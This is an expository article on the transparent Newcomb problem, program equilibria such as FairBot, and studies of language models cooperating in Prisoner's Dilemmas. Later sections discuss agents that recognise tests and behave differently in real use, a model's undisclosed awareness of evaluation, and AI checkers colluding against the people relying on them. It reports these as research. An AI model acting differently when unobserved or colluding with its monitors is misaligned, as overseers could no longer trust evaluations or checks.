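# The transparent Newcomb problem and AI agents whose reasoning others can predict

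## The transparent Newcomb problem and the ways an AI agent can be predicted

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the opaque box (one-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a good record forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected one-boxing. One-boxers therefore usually get the million, although the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box.

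In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The usual form comes from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both boxes full. The choice is hard when the agent sees the million, because leaving the $1,000 then looks like giving up money for nothing, yet agents who would take it rarely see the million.

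Some writers on AI think software agents will face this situation in practice, because others can copy software, run it in advance and read its code.

### Why the forecast concerns a policy

The agent might see a full second box or an empty one. A policy specifies what the agent would do in each case, while an act is what it actually does. The predictor forecasts one part of the policy, the agent's response to a full box. Her forecast can be correct even if the box ends up empty and the agent never sees a full one.

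This detail keeps the problem coherent. Suppose the predictor instead forecast only whether the agent would one-box, and filled the second box if so. A contrary agent could resolve to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty, which would make any forecast false. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that one philosopher avoided this by banning such policies. Drescher's rule makes the ban unnecessary. The predictor asks what the contrary agent would do if it saw a full box, concludes that it would take both, and leaves the box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. Her forecast is still correct, because it was about what the agent would do if the box were full.

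Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever policy the agent has. The four possible policies then earn, on average:

| Policy | Expected winnings | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 if the box is full, otherwise take both | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 in either case | 1,000,000p | $990,000 |
| Take both in either case | 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) | $11,000 |
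| Take both if the box is full, leave the $1,000 if it is empty | 1,001,000(1 − p) | $10,010 |

The first policy beats always taking both when p exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. The predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip because the possible prize is a thousand times the sure one. This result assumes that the predictor is right with probability p whichever policy the agent has, and not every way of predicting meets that condition.

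### Verdicts of the decision theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose effects are best. A CDT agent that sees a full box takes both boxes, because it then gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

Agents that follow evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act that is the best news about how things will go. They one-box in the original problem because one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full. In the transparent version, they can already see inside the boxes, so their choice is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain, and they too take both.

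According to MacDermott and colleagues, a CDT agent maximises E[U | do(D = d), Obs] and an EDT agent maximises E[U | D = d, Obs], where U is the payoff, D is the act and Obs is what the agent has seen. The "do" marks an intervention, which changes the act and its effects but nothing else. Both formulas take the observation as given.

The predictor can do this arithmetic too. She works out that a CDT agent who saw a full box would take both boxes, so she leaves that box empty. The agent sees $1,000 and an empty box, and takes the $1,000. It has made no mistake by its own standard. But if the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the agent finds the box full, and can choose between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, only once in a hundred meetings on average.

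Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run, including in predictions. An FDT agent that sees a full box considers what would follow if its procedure chose to take both boxes in that situation. The predictor would have worked out the same choice, so the box would probably have been empty. Taking both boxes therefore has an expected value of about $11,000, compared with about $990,000 for taking only the one box, so the agent leaves the $1,000. This reasoning is strange because the agent evaluates taking both boxes by imagining that the million is absent, even though it can see the million.

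This verdict requires only part of FDT. MacDermott and colleagues separate two ingredients of the theory. The first is a logical notion of dependence, on which changing a procedure's output changes it everywhere the procedure runs. The second is updatelessness, which means judging policies from the standpoint held before the observation was made. In their notation, an updateless agent drops Obs and chooses the decision rule instead of the act. They find that updatelessness alone accounts for one-boxing in this problem. Updateless versions of CDT and EDT one-box, while a variant of FDT that updates on what it sees takes both boxes.

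This is useful to know because the first ingredient is less well established. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a method for using observation and experiment to work out what would change if a procedure gave a different output.

Most decision theorists would still take both boxes. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) reports that this is the common view among advocates of both CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will rescue it only if she expects it to pay her $1,000 once it is safe in town. As in the transparent Newcomb problem, the benefit depends on a forecast of what the agent will do after receiving it. Many people would pay the driver yet take both boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to framing. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because gratitude and promise-keeping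 are reasons to pay a rescuer, while no one owes the predictor anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention these moral overtones.

The objection that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold is harder to dismiss. If the agent couldn't see into the second box, it would face the original Newcomb problem, take only that box, and probably leave with a million. Defenders of EDT have to accept that it can be worth paying to avoid a free and truthful look at the boxes. A CDT agent wouldn't pay for the blindfold, because it takes both boxes either way, but it would commit in advance to taking one box if it could.

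### The argument that AI agents will face it

The case for expecting such problems in practice runs roughly as follows:

1. Other parties can predict what a piece of software will do, by reading its code, running a copy of it or observing a similar system.
2. People and other programs will act on those predictions before the software makes its choice.
3. What they predict will often be the software's response to something it observes.
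4. So AI agents will face choices in which the best policy includes an act that looks wrong once the observation is in.

Premise 1 has the strongest support in the case of copying. MacDermott and colleagues point out that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracle-like predictors, whereas anyone with access to an AI system's source code or weights (the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour) can duplicate or inspect them. Neal, who defends CDT and generally opposes one-boxing, agrees that if an AI deliberates in a wholly artificial environment, a predictor can run a duplicate in the same environment on a faster computer and have a perfect forecast before the original decides.

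The condition about the environment is restrictive, because an agent that browses the web or talks to strangers receives inputs that no predictor can fully reproduce. The transparent problem is easier for the predictor than most, though, since she only needs to know how the agent would respond to one input.

Reading code is easy for a short program and much harder for a large network. When both parties are programs and each reads the other's code, they are playing a program game, the subject of the next section.

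Observing similar systems is the loosest of these methods, and it can work even on people. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% would. A predictor who knows only each person's group can correctly predict 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers. But her forecast depends only on the group, so it doesn't change when a member reconsiders and changes policy. The p in the table above therefore does not apply, and Neal argues that one should take both boxes against such a predictor, even when one of them is opaque.

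Instances of a single AI model are much more alike than the members of any category of people. They share the same weights, so given the same input they have the same probabilities of each response. Someone who has watched a thousand earlier runs has learned how the next one is likely to respond, at least until the developer updates the model.

The best examples for premise 2 come from Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They imagine testing a self-driving car by randomly choosing whether it drives carefully or aggressively each day, among drivers who cannot tell which kind of day it is. In the test, careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But when the manufacturer deploys careful cars everywhere, other drivers learn that these cars give way, and cut in front of them. Journeys get longer than the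 test suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. In support, Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying cautious autonomous vehicles.

Their other example is a recommender system. A viewer who would enjoy a cat video skips it because they know that one click will fill the page with cat videos. Whether the recommendation succeeds therefore depends on the system's whole policy as well as on the video.

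The car also illustrates premise 3. A driver who cuts in is counting on how the car will respond when it detects someone cutting in. Once the driver has cut in, braking is plainly the best act. Fewer drivers might cut in front of a car with a reputation for not braking, but such a car would not necessarily be better overall, because some drivers will misjudge and a collision does enormous harm. The example has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, but its payoffs may well favour a policy of braking.

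Bell and colleagues formalize the idea. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, normally assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the act. In a Newcomblike decision process, they may also depend directly on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent picks its acts. In their version of the original Newcomb problem, if the policy one-boxes with probability q, one-boxing gives a reward of 10 with probability q and otherwise nothing, while two-boxing gives 15 with probability q and otherwise 5. For any fixed policy, two-boxing gives 5 more on average. But the policy's overall average reward is 5 + 5q, so the best policy is always to one-box.

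A standard learner will not find the best policy. Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the value of each act and come to prefer the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and its policy settles, then it settles on what philosophers call a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are all best given that policy. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is to two-box every time, which earns 5 when 10 was available. An agent that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing and earn more as a result.

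The transparent problem fits the same model if the chance of seeing a full box equals the probability that the policy leaves the $1,000 when the box is full. Under every policy, taking both boxes when the box is full pays $1,000 more than taking only the full one. A learner that keeps trying both options therefore has a steady incentive to take both boxes, and the more often it does so, the fewer full boxes it sees.

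Bell and colleagues think that Newcomblike dynamics are common when AI systems deal with other agents, but that most real cases are only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of what surrounds a car responds to the car's actions, not to its policy. Soares has argued that people face these problems too, whenever their face or tone of voice reveals how they are going to act. Oesterheld, who co-wrote the reinforcement-learning paper, thinks the theories rarely differ in practice, though AI may expose their differences more often. The driving and recommender examples seem to support the modest version of the argument, that some AI agents already work among people who respond to their policies. But neither example involves a predictor who comes close to being right 99% of the time about one particular choice.

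### If the predictor runs a copy

Simulating the agent, one of the prediction methods in premise 1, may remove the conflict that makes the problem interesting, because the agent might be the simulation. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, contains a version of this argument, as does Neal's earlier *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

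In Neal's calculation for the opaque box, an agent that is the original loses $1,000 by one-boxing. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing causes, in the ordinary sense, the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If the two cases are equally likely, the causal gain from one-boxing is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $499,500. A CDT agent should therefore one-box, and no new decision theory is needed.

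Neal does not extend this argument to transparent boxes, but it applies there with small changes. To learn what the agent would do when it sees a full box, the predictor has to show the copy a full box, so an agent that sees the million can't conclude that it is the original. If the agent is the copy and leaves the $1,000, the original will find and take $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If the agent is equally likely to be the copy or the original, the expected net causal gain from leaving the $1,000 is $499,000. The expected gain is positive whenever the chance of being the copy exceeds one in a thousand.

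The argument assumes that the copy cannot tell it is a copy, so it does not apply to an AI model that recognises a test. It also assumes that the copy cares what the original receives. Neal finds it bizarre to suppose that a simulated person would not care. For software, this depends on the goal. A program built to maximise the balance of a particular bank account has the same aim whether it is the copy or the original, but one built to maximise reward within its current run has no reason to help the original.

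For humans, the argument also assumes functionalism, the view that a detailed enough simulation of a mind is itself conscious. Neal leaves open whether an AI and its exact duplicate would be one conscious being or two, and doubts that the right choice for an AI must also be right for a person.

Suppose the predictor runs three simulations of an agent that can randomise, and predicts the majority choice. Each simulation's choice then affects the prediction only if the other two disagree. Neal calculates that in the opaque problem the agent does best by one-boxing with probability 0.99983, which earns it eight cents more on average than always one-boxing.

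A more serious limit is that many predictors do not run a copy of the agent. Drivers who cut in front of a cautious car have not simulated it, and someone can prove from a program's code what it would do when it sees a full box without creating anything that could mistake itself for the original. A CDT agent that knows its predictor works this way can be sure it is the original, so it takes both boxes.

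## Programs that read each other's source code

Theorists can be most exact about predictors that work from an agent's code. They usually study them with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
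| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. Each player therefore does better by 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get nothing if they both defect and would get 2 each if they both cooperated.

In a program game, the players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code as input, and must then stop and output "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by replacing only their own.

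### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" in a paper of the same name. He starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares its own file with the other player's, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise.

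If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. If one player submits anything else, the files differ and the other player's program defects. The player who deviated then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, so neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to any finite game. The players all submit the same program, which contains an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. Under his "folk theorem", program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently and that give each player at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible.

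In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 0, so very unequal bargains can be equilibria. Suppose the programs have Ann always cooperate and Bob cooperate two-thirds of the time. Ann gets 1 on average and Bob gets about 2.33. Ann still has no reason to deviate, because she would then get at most 0. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so access to source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

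The equilibrium is also fragile. If one player adds a character to a comment, the program's logic stays the same, but the files no longer match and both programs defect. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, but the two programs would never have matched. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, point out that Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory.

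### FairBot and Löb's theorem

An obvious fix, running the opponent's program and copying what it does, fails when both programs use it. Each runs the other, which runs the first again, so neither ever stops.

LaVictoire and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof instead:

1. It reads the opponent's source code.
2. It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. The proof must be in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do.
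3. It cooperates if it finds a proof, and defects if it does not.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because that program's cooperation is easy to prove. It defects against a program that always defects, because no proof of cooperation exists if the proof system proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this result is harder to predict. Each needs a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

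The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ P for "Peano arithmetic proves P", and □P for the statement, within arithmetic, that P has a proof. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

Löb showed that the system can prove □P → P, the statement that P is true if provable, only when it can also prove P. This may be surprising, since □P → P means only that a proof of P in the system can be trusted.

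Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of P, so □P → P is true, and Peano arithmetic can prove this from the code. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. Both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem escapes the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, the FairBots cooperate", or Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). The argument then runs as follows:

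1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → P has a proof too. So does □Ψ, because the system can check the proof of Ψ. Together these give a proof of P.
2. The FairBots cooperate if P has a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, they cooperate.
3. Step 2 is exactly what Ψ asserts, so we have now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 implies that the FairBots cooperate.

This argument is finite, and neither FairBot has to move first. A matching argument doesn't exist for defection, because FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof that its opponent cooperates, not when it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

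Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Their code ensures that □A → B and □B → A, where □ means "it is provable that". A proof of "A and B" would yield proofs of each, and so would make both true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable. FairBots written in different programming languages therefore cooperate, which Tennenholtz's programs could not do. LaVictoire and colleagues credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev.

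"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" identifies one fault in FairBot. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and gets 2 points, when it could safely defect and get 3. The paper's alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds the proof FairBot requires and can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

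### FairBots with a limited proof budget

No computer can search through every possible proof, so FairBot as described is not a real program. LaVictoire and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that all their methods had versions with bounded proof lengths. A 2021 revision of a companion preprint, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014), added a note that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved.

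For FairBot itself, the mathematician Andrew Critch had already supplied one. It appears in Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and in the journal version, Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. FairBot(k) considers only proofs of at most k characters. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters". The preprint's theorem concerns a formula p(k) with one free variable and a computable function f from whole numbers to whole numbers, where f(k) ≻ ℰ(O(lg k)). There is then a number k̂ such that:

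If ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).

Here f(k) is the proof budget, and lg k is roughly the number of binary digits in k. ℰ bounds how much longer a proof becomes when the system restates and checks it internally, and ≻ means that the left side eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the right side. So the budget must grow faster than the length needed to write and check a proof that mentions k. Critch expects ℰ to grow at most linearly in practical theorem provers, in which case any budget that grows faster than lg k is enough.

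FairBot(k) has a budget of k, which grows much faster than that. If p(k) is the statement "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", the theorem implies that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate whenever k exceeds k̂. Critch also proves that different programs with different budgets cooperate if both budgets are large enough and both programs are "fair". A fair program cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent does, within a limit that increases with the length of the opponent's code.

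No opponent can exploit FairBot(k), whatever the size of k. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, so if the proof system is sound, it never gets −1 and its opponent never gets 3. The most an opponent can get is therefore 2. Another FairBot(k) gets this payoff if k is large enough, so the two are in equilibrium.

However, FairBot must be able to verify that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues note that it would defect against a cooperative program whose code was too complicated to analyse. Searching for a proof by checking strings in alphabetical order also takes time exponential in the proof's length. They reply that a program could try likely proofs first, and that two FairBots would finish almost immediately if each started with the known proof.

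A different worry is that the threshold k̂ might not be an ordinary whole number. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised this objection to an early preprint. The axioms of Peano arithmetic hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold in "non-standard" models, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. If k̂ were one of these extra numbers, the theorem would not show that any FairBot with an ordinary budget cooperates. Real FairBots might search to their limits, find no proof and defect.

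Later versions of the theorem answer this objection. Critch and colleagues restate a special case of the 2019 theorem in which the threshold is explicitly an ordinary natural number, chosen before the system proves anything about larger values of k. Whatever Peano arithmetic proves about all larger numbers is true of the ordinary ones, so FairBots with ordinary budgets above the threshold do cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since used a computer to check a version with an ordinary threshold, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Even the 2016 proof takes k̂ to be a point beyond which one computable function exceeds another, which seems to leave little room for the objection. But Critch's theorem does not give the size of the threshold, and Critch and colleagues list building software to calculate the necessary proof lengths as an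 open problem.

### When the kinder program does worse

Critch and colleagues call FairBot(k) DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Another program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with large budgets defect against each other and get nothing, even though CUPOD seems kinder than DUPOC because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and never takes advantage of a cooperator.

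The bounded theorem explains this result too. If p(k) is the statement "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", a short enough proof of p(k) would make p(k) true, so by the theorem such a proof exists for large k. Each program finds the proof and defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues later proved this for their proof system.

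Another of their programs cooperates if it can prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Two such programs cooperate with each other even though each one's decision depends on the other's, again because a proof that they cooperate would lead them to cooperate.

Such results can also hold when the opponent's action is uncertain. One variant cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is at least one-half and the budget is large enough, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% when q is 99%. Each program still needs a proof about the other's probability of cooperating, which is hard to obtain for most software.

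Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could fall into the same trap as CUPOD. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither knows enough to expect betrayal. If they opened their records to each other, each might correctly predict that the other would defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt a FairBot-like policy before becoming transparent. Their argument is an analogy with the theorems, and they give no example of an institution that behaved this way.

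### Running the opponent

Large neural networks are the most important systems in current AI, but it may be difficult or impossible to prove what one will output, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Running the network is much easier.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way to stop the regress. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each may start a chain of simulations, but every program in the chain has a chance ε of stopping it. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average. The last one cooperates and the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated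 games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

A program that always defects gets 3 when Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately and 0 otherwise. It averages 3ε, or 0.3 when ε is 0.1. Cooperating would get it 2, so always defecting is worse if ε is below 2/3.

Occasional defection does not pay either. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the other program earns, on average:

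3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

When ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with q, so its best response is to always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program loses only ε on average, while FairBot loses nothing.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) proves that Oesterheld's program and FairBot also cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, Oesterheld's program does too, either immediately or by copying FairBot's move. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and so would make the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. This means designers don't have to agree in advance on whether to use proofs or simulations.

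With three or more players, the original program may never finish running. If it simulates two opponents, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the number can grow without limit when ε is small. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program first draw a random time step and then simulate the others only at earlier steps. If the programs share a source of random numbers, this method gives a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for any number of players, except for payoffs exactly at a threat point.

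Without shared random numbers, no such theorem holds. In a counterexample from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. The other two programs each detect this independently in their simulations, at most three-quarters of the time. As a result, they too rarely both hire lawyers, and the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, full cooperation is impossible in this game for any programs that use each other's code only by running it.

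This limit does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, −1 from their own cooperation and +3 from the other player's. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games with this payoff structure, even without shared random numbers. They also suggest that program games could model language models that act on prompts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in program games.

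### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

LaVictoire and colleagues say that the Prisoner's Dilemma is analogous to Newcomb's problem when the players are programs that exchange source code. The program reading the code is the predictor, and the program it reads is a policy because it fixes a response to every possible opponent.

The transparent version is an even closer match. Once FairBot has found its proof, it is like an agent that sees a full box. Its opponent is certain to cooperate, and defecting would score 3 instead of 2. But an opponent could never prove that a program cooperates if it is built to defect at that point. Such a program would therefore never find a proof that FairBot cooperates, just as an agent who would take both boxes rarely sees the million.

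Critch takes this as a challenge to CDT. He imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, printing their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so causal reasoning seems to favour printing "defect". But no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Critch concludes that CDT is inadequate for algorithms that reason about each other's code.

That conclusion depends on treating the printing as the moment of choice. At that moment FairBot is only following its code, not weighing options. The designer made the choice earlier, by submitting the program, and that choice affects the opponent, whose program reads the code and responds to it. Against a FairBot with a large budget, submitting another FairBot causes a payoff of 2, while submitting a constant defector causes a payoff of 0. A designer who follows CDT therefore submits FairBot. Tennenholtz's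 equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so it doesn't require a new decision theory either.

The best program to submit still depends on what the designer expects the opponent to submit. Suppose the opponent has submitted FairBot with probability r, an unconditional cooperator with probability s, and otherwise an unconditional defector. Submitting FairBot earns 2r + 2s on average, and submitting an unconditional defector earns 3s. FairBot is the better choice if r is more than half of s, so a designer who expects many unconditional cooperators and few FairBots should submit a defector.

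CDT gives a different answer if the submitted program is a CDT agent that chooses after its opponent has read its code. Such an agent would defect even after proving that its opponent cooperates, so FairBot would defect against it and both would get nothing. According to CDT, its designer should have submitted a different program. The CDT agent in the transparent Newcomb problem is in the same position, since it would also gain by committing in advance.

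## Partly predictable agents and how language models behave

FairBot and similar programs are a few lines long, and their opponents can read every line. Nobody can read a large neural network that way. An opponent might know only how the network answered some test questions, or which company trained it. The results about program games may not apply to players who know so little about each other.

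Duclaux and colleagues address this objection in a paper from November 2026. They begin with the fully transparent case, which they formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code. This checking helps because people easily make mistakes about programs that search for proofs about each other, and the paper refutes one of Critch and colleagues' examples.

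Their proof that FairBot defects against CUPOD, while CUPOD cooperates, is short. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. So when the two programs meet, they must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

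### Signals instead of source code

In the partly transparent version, a program receives a signal instead of its opponent's code. The signal gives a probability for each program that the opponent might have submitted. If it always gives the true program a probability of 1, this is an ordinary program game. If the signal is the same whatever the opponent submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

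The program also needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. In Duclaux and colleagues' rule, it adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which they call its caution. At a caution of 0.8, FairBot cooperates if the signal gives at least 80% probability to programs that provably cooperate with it. FairBot can now lose to a defector, because the actual opponent may not be one of those programs.

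Their main theorem applies when both players have "undetectable deviations". A player has these if, whatever program they submit and whatever signal it receives, they could get any action they want by substituting another program that looks the same to the opponent. The pure equilibria (those in which neither player randomises between programs) then produce exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

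Suppose both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player substitutes a lookalike that defects, the other program receives the same signal and still cooperates. The first player then gets 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

So the kind of information a signal reveals matters, as well as the amount. An opponent could know a system's developer, size and training data and still be unable to detect a change in how the system acts. The predictor in Neal's example can't detect such a change either, because it knows only which group people belong to. If an agent could change its response to a full box without changing anything the predictor observes, it would lose nothing by taking the extra $1,000.

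Testing is the obvious way to learn about a network that nobody can read. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can deviate undetectably on any input outside the test set. Testing therefore constrains an agent only if the agent cannot tell tests from real use. For example, a predictor might show an agent a box of fake money a thousand times. If the agent recognises the fakes, it can leave the $1,000 in every trial and take both boxes when the money is real. Some language models do recognise tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and does not always mention it in its written reasoning.

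### How much transparency cooperation needs

To study the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier. The programs were FairBot, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, and four that simulate how the opponent treats simple programs such as those last two. They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution. They also used two sets of signals, one that made programs hard to tell apart if they behaved similarly and one that did so if their code was similar. For each combination, they listed the equilibria and also simulated populations in which the programs with above-average payoffs spread.

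With full transparency, some equilibria had full cooperation, others had none, and in one both players cooperated 11 times in 18. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players submitted it with a probability of at least one-ninth. Every simulated population ended up cooperating fully.

When transparency was only partial, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. At a caution of 0.8, with signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached one. Less cautious programs could cooperate at lower transparency. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency, because the programs would act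 only on certainty.

These thresholds apply to eight hand-picked programs, so 0.48 has no wider significance. They also depend on an unsolved problem in logic, which is how long a proof must be to show that another proof search has failed. The answer determines FairBot's results against two of the eight programs. Duclaux and colleagues assume that such proofs are too long for FairBot to find. If FairBot can find them, populations still cooperate when transparency is high, but there is no single threshold. The researchers acknowledge that these toy programs are very different from neural networks. Their practical concern is that AI systems assigned to check each other could cooperate against the people relying on the checks.

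### Language models that know they are similar

Language models cannot read each other's weights in any useful way, but they could learn how similar they are. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models on a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt gave a similarity score for the two players, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and the researchers sampled each decision ten times. In this first experiment, the score was not based on any measurement.

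| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from never to always, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% cooperation when the score was 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation |

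When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated did so out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another model check the reasoning for 17 justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent at every score, while maximising the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. As the score rose, the models argued more often that similar players would choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, which is CDT reasoning and leads to defection even at a score of 100%.

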